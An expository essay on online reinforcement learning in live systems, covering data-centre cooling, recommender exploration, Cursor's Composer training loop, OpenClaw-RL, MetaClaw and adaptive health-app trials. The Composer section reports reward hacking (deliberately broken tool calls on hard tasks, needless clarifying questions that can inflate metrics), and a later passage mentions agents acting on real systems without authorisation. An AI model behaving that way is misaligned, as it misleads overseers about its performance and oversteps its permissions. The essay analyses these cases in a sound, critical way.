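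One of the controller's actions could easily have alarmed the staff. It set a chiller to 47°F, although the water supply had an upper limit of 45°F. The chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the supply pipe's sensor, so the supply still read 45°F. If the supply sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have exceeded the limit even though the records showed no violation.

### Later deployments

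Companies have published little about what has been deployed since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from Luo and colleagues as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source has established that a reinforcement learning controller runs it. The distinction depends partly on terminology, since Lazic and colleagues call their own system model-based reinforcement learning, while others class it as predictive control.

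*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* also cites Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported energy savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. Their controller used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records, so the result supports learned cooling control but gives little evidence about exploration during operation.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that operators of very large data centres have used predictive models to adjust cooling, but that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of these predictions to the energy actually saved. A company's announcement that it uses AI for cooling therefore doesn't show whether the system explores or how much energy it saves.

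### What a simulator and a single site can show

Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, reported a 22 percent improvement in a simulated data centre. Comparing this with the 9 and 13 percent at the real sites doesn't show how much of a simulated saving survives in practice, because the baselines differed. Moriyama and colleagues compared their controller with one built into the simulator, while Luo and colleagues compared theirs with rules that engineers had improved just before the test. The buildings and climates also differed.

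Researchers can repeat a simulated run as often as they like, which is the main advantage of a simulator. Jarne Ornia and colleagues could train ten controllers for each setting and see how much the results varied. Luo and colleagues had one run per building and couldn't test their safeguards one at a time, because each comparison would have taken months. Researchers can also let a simulated plant overheat to find out whether the fallback works.

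But a simulator contains only the problems its designers thought of. Luo and colleagues encountered sensors that drifted or got stuck, conflicting limits, and equipment whose efficiency jumped after cleaning. A live test is better evidence than a simulation of how a controller copes with such problems, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to allow exploration.

A live test provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a controller runs a plant for 45 days, about half of a three-month test, without a serious failure. If days are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still one serious failure every 16 days on average. Lowering that bound to one a year would take about three years without a failure, and the controller would have to stay much the same throughout. A controller that retrains every day doesn't meet that condition, so operators have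 to rely more on fixed limits and a tested fallback than on its past record.

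## Live tests in recommenders and coding assistants

An online service can test a change on millions of people, so it can detect much smaller effects than engineers can in a single building. But it can still badly misjudge the value of exploration, because users notice a poor recommendation immediately, while the benefit of what the service learns from it comes later and often goes to people outside the experiment.

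### Splitting the videos as well as the users

A video platform constantly receives new videos, and its recommender, the system that picks what each user sees, can't be sure how good a video is until people have watched it. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) note that A/B tests of exploration often find no effect or a negative effect on engagement. *UnifiedRL* (2024), a paper on a large recommender, warns that too much exploration significantly harms users' experience and can drive them away. On that platform, exploring by adding random noise often took five days or more to produce enough data for one round of training.

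Ordinary A/B tests miss much of the benefit of exploration because all users share one catalogue. Suppose a platform shows extra new videos to a random half of its users, and a few of these videos turn out to be excellent. After training on the logged responses, the recommender starts showing those few to everyone. Both halves then benefit from the good videos, but only the first half was also shown the extra bad ones, so the comparison makes exploration look worse than it is.

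Splitting the videos as well as the users keeps a video discovered by one group from reaching another. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test in which engineers divided the catalogue into separate slices and showed each slice to a different group of users.

A test should include about the same share of videos as of users. Suppose a full launch would give ten million new videos 100 million trial showings, or ten each. A test on 5 percent of users produces only 5 million showings. Across all ten million videos, that is one showing for every two videos, which is too few to discover much. Limiting the test to 5 percent of the videos brings the average back to ten showings each, as in a full launch.

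The test in *Online Matching* divided roughly ten million recent videos into ten slices and gave one slice to 6 percent of user traffic. The catalogue of videos in circulation grew, and the main measure of engagement fell by 0.05 percent. If that measure was viewing time, someone who watches for an hour a day lost about two seconds. Exploration had reduced engagement much more in a similar test on 2 percent of traffic, because fewer users were trying out a slightly larger set of videos.

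A bigger catalogue is useful only if it benefits users, and a test that splits the catalogue measures this poorly because everyone in it has fewer videos than usual to choose from. Bi and colleagues therefore measured how much exploration enlarges the catalogue, then ran separate experiments on how catalogue size affects users over a longer period, including one that withheld part of the catalogue. They conclude that exploration benefits users in the long run. The evidence is indirect, because the videos that exploration adds may be more or less valuable to users than the ones that were withheld.

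A platform can make exploration more predictable by confining it to one slot on the page. It can then state in advance how much of each person's feed is experimental, though not which video will fill the slot.

### Surprises that users enjoy

Some exploration may bring benefits sooner. A recommender that follows only known interests will show a cooking fan more and more cooking videos until she gets bored. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) that users benefit directly when a system helps them find new interests. They tested this on a Google platform with billions of users.

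Chen and colleagues tried three ways of making the platform's recommender explore more. The recommender learned from logged data and chose hundreds of candidates from ten million items for a separate system to rank. Before the changes, the recommender already picked some candidates at random.

- An entropy bonus rewarded randomness in the choice of items, like the bonus in SAC.
- A multiplier made a reward count four times as much if the user enjoyed an item on a topic that she had not engaged with in the past seven days.
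- A flag in the user's history marked these successful surprises, so that the recommender could follow them up. They used this together with the multiplier.

The multiplier applies only when the user likes the surprise. Suppose the cooking fan would enjoy 60 percent of further cooking videos and 20 percent of jazz videos, and would like each of those videos equally. With a multiplier of 4, a jazz video is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average and a cooking video 0.6, so the recommender learns to offer jazz. If she would enjoy only 10 percent of jazz videos, their average value falls to 0.4 and the recommender keeps offering cooking videos.

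Before the live tests, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on logged data. Accuracy in the table measures how well the recommender identified items that users later chose. Serendipity is the average share of recommendations that were enjoyable and on a topic new to the user.

| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
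| Entropy bonus (weight 0.5) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Multiplier | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Multiplier and flag | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

The entropy bonus and the multiplier made recommendations about equally diverse, but the bonus reduced accuracy by 24 percent and the multiplier by 10 percent. Only the multiplier increased serendipity.

In the live tests, the entropy bonus did not significantly improve users' overall enjoyment, and a weight of 0.5 made it slightly worse. The multiplier improved enjoyment significantly, and the improvement grew over the six-week test. Adding the flag helped further in a two-week test. With each change, users also came back to the platform on more days. Chen and colleagues also tried defining a surprise as an item from a new content provider instead of a new topic, which had looked promising on logged data but made no difference to enjoyment in the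 live test.

These results are good evidence that people like well-chosen surprises, but weaker evidence for exploration in the sense of trying things to learn from them. The multiplier changes the reward, so a recommender that fully exploits the new reward will offer surprises even when it has nothing left to learn. The entropy bonus is closer to plain random exploration, and it brought users no measurable benefit. But the tests split only the users, so if the bonus uncovered good items, the comparison group would have received them too. The bonus may therefore have been more useful than it looked.

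### New items through a few checked updates

Exploration is riskier when a catalogue contains items the recommender has never shown, because its log has no results for them and a model that guesses their value from their features may overrate them. In October 2025, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues proposed introducing such items through two to five policy updates, each of which must pass a calculated check before deployment (*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*).

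The calculation estimates a new policy's average reward by reweighting the old log towards that policy's likely choices, as Daoudi and colleagues do, and then subtracts a margin for error. Items that were never shown have no entries in the log, so they count as earning nothing. Suppose the floor is 95 percent of the existing recommender's reward, and the new policy chooses among the old items 10 percent better than the existing one. The new policy can then give the new items at most about 14 percent of showings, and less after the margin is subtracted.

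A recommender that has to pass this test with a single update therefore hardly tries anything new. Kiyohara and colleagues call their solution DEPSUE. It applies the floor to the average of all the policies used so far, much as conservative exploration puts a floor under a running total. If Vₖ is the average reward of the k-th policy and C is the floor, the requirement is

V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ ≥ k·C

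DEPSUE uses the rewards earned by policies already deployed and a cautious estimate of the next policy's reward. If the existing recommender earns 1.00, the floor on average reward is 0.95 and the first policy earned 1.05, then the second needs an estimate of only 0.85. The first policy's log also includes results for any new items it showed, so the estimate for the second policy can give those items credit.

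Kiyohara and colleagues tested DEPSUE on existing datasets, not on live users. In one test, the system chose labels for documents from 8,000 that the existing policy used and 2,000 new ones. A correct label earned a reward 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent. The table gives average reward relative to the existing policy, then the share of choices that were new labels.

| Method | Poor existing policy | Medium | Near-optimal |
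|---|---|---|---|
| Random new label 5% of the time | 0.992 / 5.0% | 0.984 / 5.0% | 0.978 / 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, 1 update | 1.094 / 9.1% | 1.099 / 3.2% | 1.038 / 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, 2 updates | 1.057 / 10.0% | 1.087 / 3.6% | 1.030 / 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, 5 updates | 1.032 / 10.8% | 1.010 / 6.7% | 0.968 / 2.4% |

Two methods without the check earned 0.56 to 0.84 of the existing policy's reward and fell below the floor in all 30 runs. DEPSUE did far better, and more updates let it try more new labels but reduced its reward somewhat. With five updates and a near-optimal existing policy, it fell below the floor in 2 of 30 runs. The guarantee allows that rate, but it is not the perfect safety that Kiyohara and colleagues report for this test.

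In that setting, the simple rule in the first row tried twice as many new labels as DEPSUE with five updates, earned slightly more and never fell below the floor. A team with a good recommender might therefore prefer to reserve 5 percent of showings for new items, which is also easier to explain to users and managers. DEPSUE's advantage was largest where the existing policy was poor.

Because the minimum applies to the running total, good results from earlier policies can offset a bad policy later. In the label test, DEPSUE limited this effect by counting at most 1.05 for each earlier policy. But after four policies at that level, the fifth would need to reach only 5 × 0.95 − 4 × 1.05 = 0.55, a little over half the usual quality.

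### A coding model that changes every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor in which a language model called Composer writes and changes software at the user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on its customers' reactions. Coding models usually learn in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to simulate, so Cursor trains Composer with real users.

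Each training cycle has five steps.

1. Customers work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
3. The training system calculates a change to all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
4. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including the company's CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, meaning tasks on which it has become worse.
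5. If the results are good, the new version goes to customers.

The cycle takes about five hours, so a customer could use four or five versions in a day. Cursor updates the model this often so that the training data comes from the version it is training, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Batched learning theory suggests that far fewer updates could be enough in a simple bandit problem, but it assumes that old data stays as useful as new data.

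Cursor's procedure resembles the change plans that regulators approve in advance, except that the company chooses the tests and judges the results itself. Such tests can also miss a slow decline. If each version is 0.1 percent worse than the one before, no single test is likely to detect the difference, but after 50 releases, or about ten days at the fastest release rate, the loss is about 5 percent. An engineer could guard against this by also comparing every new version with a fixed older one.

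Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. The company published these figures without error ranges or the number of customers involved.

At this scale, chance is probably a smaller concern than whether these measures capture what customers want. If customers had been keeping 80 percent of edits, the gain was about 1.8 percentage points. With 10,000 independent edits in each group, the standard error of the difference would be under 0.6 points, and Cursor handles far more edits than that. But a customer may keep an edit either because it is good or because she has not yet found the bug in it.

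Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they control exploration. A language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so two customers with the same request can get different code even without a deliberate experiment. This gives training some variety. It is unknown whether Cursor adds more randomness or tries behaviour that its current estimates rank lower. Its results therefore provide evidence about frequent updates, but little evidence about how much exploration customers would accept.

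### When the reward teaches the wrong behaviour

Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions on which Composer learned something that nobody intended. Both came from gaps in how Cursor calculated rewards.

Composer uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because the discarded examples never gave it a negative reward.

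Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and an example with a broken call is discarded, so it counts as neither good nor bad. On a task that Composer completes 20 percent of the time, a proper attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Each failed attempt makes proper attempts at such tasks a little less likely and broken calls relatively more likely. On a task with a 70 percent chance of success, a proper attempt earns 0.4 on average and remains the better choice. Broken calls would therefore show up mainly on hard tasks, where users expect some failures anyway. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

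The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking them when the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

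This kind of change can make the published measures look better. Suppose the model makes one edit for each of 100 requests, and customers keep 90 percent of the edits on the 80 easy requests and 40 percent on the 20 hard ones, or 80 edits in all. If the model instead asks a question on half of the hard requests, customers keep 76 of 90 edits, or 84 percent. That gain is more than twice the one Cursor reported, although no edit has improved. Cursor's A/B figures don't include how often Composer made an edit, so this effect could have contributed to the reported gain.

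To customers, these were unannounced changes in how a familiar tool behaved. Random exploration makes single responses harder to predict, but they still vary around a stable pattern. Here the pattern changed between versions, and an engineer who knew the previous version well could not have predicted the change without spotting the flaw in the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults easier to catch, because a simulated test records a higher score, whereas real customers complain when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave a task visibly unfinished, but less convincing for unnecessary questions, which may only mildly annoy each customer. The company found those by tracking editing rates. Models can also exploit flaws in their rewards during simulated training. Cursor warned that a later model, Composer 2.5, was more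 prone to this because it had trained on more artificial tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

### Assistants that update without a release test

Cursor pools the reactions of many customers and tests each version before release. Researchers have also built systems that adapt an assistant to one person or a small group, often with much less checking. Two of these systems appeared in March 2026, both designed for OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's computer and in messaging apps.

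*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant while people are using it. After each response, a second model uses what happened next, such as the user's reply or an error message, to rate the response as good, bad or neutral. If the user wrote something like "you should have checked the file first", the second model also turns this into a short hint. The training system compares how likely the assistant's words would have been with and without the hint, then trains the assistant to respond more as it would with the hint.

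In the tests with simulated users, the system updated the model after every 16 samples. New weights take effect only at set points, so a user never meets a half-updated model. The system's four parts serve the model, host its environment, judge its responses and train it, but none of them tests a new version before people use it. Sixteen samples is also very little data compared with the billions of tokens in each of Cursor's cycles. Jackson and colleagues warn that customers' reactions are noisy and that training on them requires large batches to make progress.

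Wang and colleagues instead limit the size of each update. Once an update has made a token 28 percent more likely, or 20 percent less likely, the training formula stops rewarding further change in that direction. They also cap the influence of any single hint. These limits slow unwanted drift but don't always stop it. In an experiment with tool use, responses kept getting longer. By the end, the length limit was cutting off half of the responses without the cap on hints and a fifth with it.

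In their main test, Wang and colleagues had another language model simulate the users. It played a student who wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first response suited the user three times in a row. When all three users shared one model, this took 10.3 sessions on average. Two systems that stored information about the user instead of changing the weights took 14.5 and 14.9.

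When each user had a separate model, the advantage disappeared, with training taking 15.0 sessions and both memory systems taking 15.1. For the student, training was clearly slower, at 19.2 sessions against 13.4 for the better memory system. An assistant's only user may therefore gain little from changing its weights, and stored notes are much easier to inspect and delete.

Sharing a model among users speeds up learning but makes the model less predictable for each user, since one person's complaints can change the responses that others get. The three simulated users wanted different things on different tasks, so their wishes hardly conflicted. The test doesn't show what would happen if one user wanted long answers to a question and another wanted short answers to the same question.

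Live use also limits what the system can learn from each request. Wang and colleagues let the model attempt each task in a cloud environment eight times and learn from the differences between attempts, whereas a real user normally gets only one response. A system could explore by giving a response it expects to be slightly worse, but a coding assistant can delete files or send messages, so a poor choice may do lasting damage.

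*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates fast changes from slow ones. When the assistant fails at tasks, another language model analyzes the failures and writes short instructions, called skills, such as always making a backup before changing a file. The system adds relevant skills to the assistant's prompt, the text it reads before responding, where they take effect immediately. The system updates the assistant's weights only when enough data has accumulated and the user is away. It counts the user as away during sleeping hours they have set, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in their calendar.

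The system waits to avoid interrupting users, because the assistant stops briefly while the system swaps the weights. The published procedure puts the new weights into use as soon as training finishes, which leaves no time for anyone to test them, so a user may come back from lunch to an assistant that behaves differently. The skills are easier to follow because they are in plain language, but they also take effect without anyone's approval. The collection of skills only grows, and a rule that suited one project may turn up in another months later.

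Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. The table shows results for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A file task counted as complete only if the output passed every automatic check.

| Version | Accuracy, 30-day test | File tasks completed | Accuracy, 14-day test | File tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
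| Skills only | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Skills and new weights | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Written skills improved accuracy in both tests, but in the 30-day test the model completed more file tasks only after its weights had changed. In one case a skill specified the date format, but the model still left out a required field until after training. Scores on multiple-choice questions fell slightly with the new weights, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the model's shift towards working on files. A regression test before release could have shown this drop to the operator, who might still have accepted it for the larger gain.

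Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and caution that the size of the gains may not carry over to real use. Simulated workdays also leave out how people react when an assistant changes. A real user might give it harder work as it improves, or stop trusting it after one bad surprise, and either would change the data it learns from next.

An operator can also pause training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Later that month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. At both companies, agents had acted on real computer systems without authorisation. A pause prevents new versions from appearing, but versions already in use keep the behaviour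 they have learned.

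## Clinical trials of phone-based health support that learns as it runs

Researchers who test a learning system on patients have to specify beforehand what the system will do, so that others can judge the trial and repeat it. They therefore have much less freedom than Cursor, which can release a new model several times a day and change the reward when something looks wrong.

These trials test phone apps that encourage a habit such as walking or brushing teeth. At set times, often twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send the user a prompt. Sensors in a watch or toothbrush record what the user does next, and the algorithm learns from the result. Researchers call such an app a just-in-time adaptive intervention.

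### Few decisions and easily annoyed users

A single badly timed prompt does almost no harm, but the harm adds up over many prompts. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that people can find an app burdensome, get used to its messages, and finally delete it. Suppose each unwelcome prompt has a 1 percent chance of making a user delete the app. After 70 such prompts, about half the users will have deleted it, and the algorithm can no longer help them or learn from them.

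The algorithm also has very little data about each person. Two decisions a day for ten weeks make only 140 decisions, while the website in earlier examples had a million visitors. Gazi and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a good regret bound can still do very badly at the start, and that worst-case bounds are often too conservative to guide a design. Designers often choose a simple model they know is somewhat wrong, because a more accurate one would need more data than they will ever have.

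In the drug trials that Thompson had in mind, doctors have no use for the algorithm once they know which drug is better. In an adaptive app, the algorithm is part of the treatment and goes into wider use along with the messages if the trial succeeds, so the trial has to test both.

Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which the algorithm learns while people use the app, then researchers analyse the data and redesign the system for its next deployment. Exploration is therefore more valuable, because researchers also need data for the next version, which may have different users, sensors or messages. A system that only had to serve its current users could stop testing once there was fairly strong evidence of what worked.

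### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients from university dental clinics, about five every two weeks. Each took part for 70 days and received an electric toothbrush with sensors. The app either sent a prompt or sent nothing in the hour before each patient's usual morning and evening brushing times. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), written before the trial, the planned messages included feedback on earlier brushing, dental advice, and chances to win a gift for oneself or a charity.

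In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) explain that the team scored each brushing session as the number of seconds of brushing minus the seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. Someone who brushes for 110 seconds and presses too hard for 15 of them scores 95.

The algorithm's reward is this score minus a penalty for sending prompts. An algorithm that maximized only the next session's score would send a prompt whenever it was predicted to add a few seconds, however tired of prompts the person was. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed the reward to account for this fatigue in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*. If a prompt would add 5 seconds tonight but take 6 seconds off later sessions through annoyance, its value is −1, and the algorithm should not send it.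 The actual penalty is only a rough estimate of such delayed effects, but it lets a simple contextual bandit stand in for a method that plans ahead.

Before each decision, the algorithm uses four inputs: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person brushed over the past week, how many prompts they got in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. It estimates the benefit of a prompt as a weighted sum of these inputs and a constant. Like Thompson sampling, it keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate of each.

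Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with a probability equal to the chance that the benefit is above zero. Oralytics uses

π = E[ρ(benefit)]

where ρ is a smooth S-shaped curve and the average is over the current distribution of the weights. Suppose the algorithm is almost certain that a prompt adds half a second of brushing. Thompson sampling would send it nearly every time. With a gentle curve, Oralytics would send it only slightly more often than it would a useless one, because the size of the benefit matters as well as the certainty.

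All participants shared one model, so the early participants did much of the exploring for the later ones. After the first week, the model could have drawn on at most 70 decisions from five people, but somebody who joined in the spring got a policy based on thousands. To test the shared model, the team simulated the trial 500 times with it and 500 times with a separate model for each person. Brushing scores averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate models. The difference is too large to be simulation noise but too small to matter much for dental health. The team detected no difference among people who brushed poorly.

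### Whether Oralytics learned anything

A software fault spoiled the records of seven participants, so Trella and colleagues analysed the other 72. They picked 16 situations, such as an evening after a week of poor brushing. For each one, they tracked the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit, divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. If this ratio rises from week to week, the algorithm seems to be learning that prompts help in that situation.

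It can also rise by chance, so for each situation the team simulated 500 trials in which prompts made no difference in that situation, and checked whether the real trial stood out from the simulated ones.

- In the evening, for a person with a recent average score of about 28 seconds, few recent prompts and no use of the app the day before, the algorithm learned that a prompt helps. The simulated trials without a benefit looked clearly different, so this was probably real learning.
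- In the morning, for a person who scored about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app, it learned that a prompt doesn't help. This also stood out from the simulations.
- In the morning, for a poor brusher with many recent prompts who had not opened the app, the estimated benefit climbed during the trial. The simulated trials showed much the same climb, so it was probably chance.

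The last result is a useful warning because a chart of that climb would have persuaded many readers. The evidence for the other two is good but not conclusive. Checking 16 situations at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce nearly one false alarm on average, and the team built its simulator from the same 72 people's data. The test also examines the algorithm's estimates about prompts, not how much the algorithm improved people's brushing.

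### Limits of 0.2 and 0.8 over 140 decisions

The Oralytics algorithm must keep the probability of each action between fixed limits, so it can never settle on always sending a prompt or never sending one. Two similar apps, HeartSteps and MiWaves, also have such limits. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, a participant with 140 decisions would receive between 28 and 112 prompts on average.

The algorithm sends this person an expected 28 prompts or more (0.2 × 140), whatever it has learned. It also withholds an expected 28 or more, so the expected number of prompts is between 28 and 112. The actual number varies. If the probability stays at 0.2 throughout, about 3 percent of participants get fewer than 20 prompts.

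These limits let researchers keep comparing prompting with not prompting throughout the trial. In each week of 14 decisions, the algorithm is expected to send at least 2.8 prompts and withhold at least 2.8. If people stop responding to prompts in week six, the data can show the change. If the algorithm had settled on constant prompting, there would be no occasions without a prompt for comparison.

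The limits also help researchers who later reweight the results to estimate how another policy would have performed. Reweighting divides each result by the probability of the action taken, so a minimum probability of 0.2 means no result is multiplied by more than five. With a minimum of 0.01, the result from a single unusual evening could be multiplied by a hundred.

Keeping the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8 weakens personalisation. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing for one participant in the evening and takes away 10 seconds in the morning. Over 70 evenings and 70 mornings, the ideal policy prompts every evening and never in the morning, which gains 700 seconds. Tossing a coin each time gains nothing on average. The best policy within the limits sends an expected 56 prompts in the evening and 14 in the morning, for a gain of 560 − 140 = 420 seconds, or 60 percent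 of the ideal improvement over coin tossing. Limits of 0.4 and 0.6 would guarantee at least 56 expected prompts and 56 expected silences, but would allow at most 20 percent of that improvement.

This loss never shrinks, because the algorithm takes the wrong action one time in five even after it has identified the right one. In the theorems on bandits, by contrast, exploration can decrease as evidence builds up. Gazi and colleagues say that the limits in HeartSteps probably reduced the immediate reward and made the data more useful for designing the next version. Current participants bear part of the burden of that improvement. Someone who dislikes every prompt still gets about 28, and if each prompt carries a 1 percent risk that they delete the app, about a quarter of such people would delete it.

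Limits on the probability of sending a prompt make the total number of prompts predictable, but each prompt remains uncertain. A researcher who knows the policy exactly can be at most 80 percent sure whether tonight's prompt will come, unless she also has the random numbers used to decide. This uncertainty matters little for a toothbrushing reminder, because people don't plan their evenings around it.

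### Rules settled before the first participant

The US National Institutes of Health requires researchers to register the trials it funds in advance, and Trella and colleagues include any learning algorithm in that requirement. The algorithm may change its policy during the trial, but only by the registered rule. Its inputs, reward, limits and update times all stay as planned. This resembles the change plans that regulators approve for medical devices.

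Oralytics updated its model every Sunday morning, using all participants' data so far. The policy stayed fixed between updates, so staff could calculate the probability of a prompt in any situation. A participant's probability of getting a prompt still varied from day to day with their brushing and app use.

Keeping the rule fixed makes a poor design harder to correct. Cursor noticed that its model was asking too many questions and changed the reward. A trial team that found a similar fault would have to wait for the next trial or depart from its registered plan, which Gazi and colleagues say can invalidate the results. Careful preparation therefore matters more, but the Oralytics team had little data to prepare with. Its earlier study had recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days without sending any messages. The researchers could use the records to see how people brush, but had to make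 assumptions about how people would respond to prompts. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023, which came before the final version.

### How HeartSteps and MiWaves differed

HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to walk, and its first trial used no learning algorithm. At each decision time, the app chose at random, with fixed odds of 60 to 40, whether to send an activity suggestion. This was pure exploration, and the odds for every participant were known before the trial began. The researchers used the results to estimate when suggestions led to more steps in the following half hour, and how this effect changed over time.

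The second trial introduced reinforcement learning. Its participants had mildly raised blood pressure, while the first group had been healthy but inactive, so data from the first trial were a helpful but imperfect guide. The designers used those data to choose the algorithm's inputs, set its prior, and test versions of it in simulation. They also used them to estimate how a suggestion affects later activity, and added that estimate to the reward. This let the algorithm partly account for later effects without having to learn them from a few weeks of noisy data.

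HeartSteps learned about each person separately, so one user's reactions could not change what another received. This made it easier to follow how the system treated a single participant. But every new user had to go through an early period of poorly informed decisions, which only the first trial's data helped shorten.

MiWaves is for young adults who regularly use cannabis. It decides twice a day whether to send a message with strategies for changing behaviour, based on recent cannabis use, the time of day and recent engagement, according to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025). It updated its policy daily, whereas Oralytics did so weekly. Daily updates can bring a new policy to users sooner, but they leave staff less time to examine it.

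HeartSteps has had four deployments, and a fifth is in preparation. Between deployments, the researchers have dropped suggestions that didn't work, added sensors, changed the reward and moved to new groups of users. An algorithm that only updated its own estimates could not have made any of these changes.

### Software faults during the trials

Oralytics and MiWaves both ran with live monitoring. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* and sort problems by severity. Red is for faults that could do the most damage, such as sending far too many prompts or a probability outside its limits. Yellow is for faults that a prepared fallback can handle, such as missing sensor data. Green is for incidents that staff still have to document so that analysts can allow for them later.

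The red checks for prompt numbers and probabilities found no problems in either trial. The learning rules stayed within their limits, and the problems that did occur came from the surrounding software.

Every morning, Oralytics scheduled prompts for all of a participant's remaining days in the trial. A new schedule normally replaced the old one the next morning, but if the system failed, the phone kept using the last one it had. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023, when 23 people were in the trial, and for two days in January 2024, when 24 were. Saved schedules covered up to 188 decisions during these outages, under 2 percent of the total. However, the phone collected a new schedule only when the participant opened the app, so people who were losing interest were the last to get an improved policy.

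Oralytics had two other fallbacks. If the service could not build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. If a record was faulty, the system kept it but left it out of the next update. Randomizing prompts with a known probability gives analysts usable data even when scheduling fails. Sending no prompts would annoy fewer people, but it would mix the effect of missing prompts with the effects of whatever else was wrong that day. Randomizing is acceptable here only because sending a prompt and withholding it are both harmless, whereas a dosing system would need to fall back on a safe dose.

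In MiWaves, if the algorithm failed to choose an action, the central software chose one by the same coin toss. If an update failed, the system kept the previous policy. This happened when a computer ran out of memory during a daily update, and the next day's update succeeded. After two such failures, the developers added a warning, which went off once before the trial ended.

Some faults reached participants. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm had chosen correctly, but another program had not waited long enough for the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. Had staff missed this, analysts might have counted prompts that nobody received and concluded that prompts don't work. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent sign-ups without passing the change to the algorithm, and one participant received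 a message meant for another. The mistake was minor because the message was about cannabis, but a similar mistake involving insulin could have been fatal. The developers fixed the fault within a day.

Oralytics staff made the most serious checks by hand, because they had too little time to automate them before the trial. The MiWaves team had more time and could learn from Oralytics. Its alerts were more specific, and its developers found the causes of problems faster.

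### How identical trials can reach opposite conclusions

A trial can go exactly to plan and still give a result that a second identical trial would contradict. Zhang and colleagues show this with an artificial example in which each participant has two decision points. A prompt has no effect at the first, but it lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second because people have grown tired of prompts.

Suppose 100,000 people take part, and the algorithm is epsilon-greedy with limits of 0.2 and 0.8. Half the participants get a prompt at the first decision. The prompt has no effect, so the two halves do almost equally well, and any small difference between them is due to chance. At the second decision, the algorithm sends prompts to 80 percent of people if the prompted half did slightly better, and to 20 percent if the other half did.

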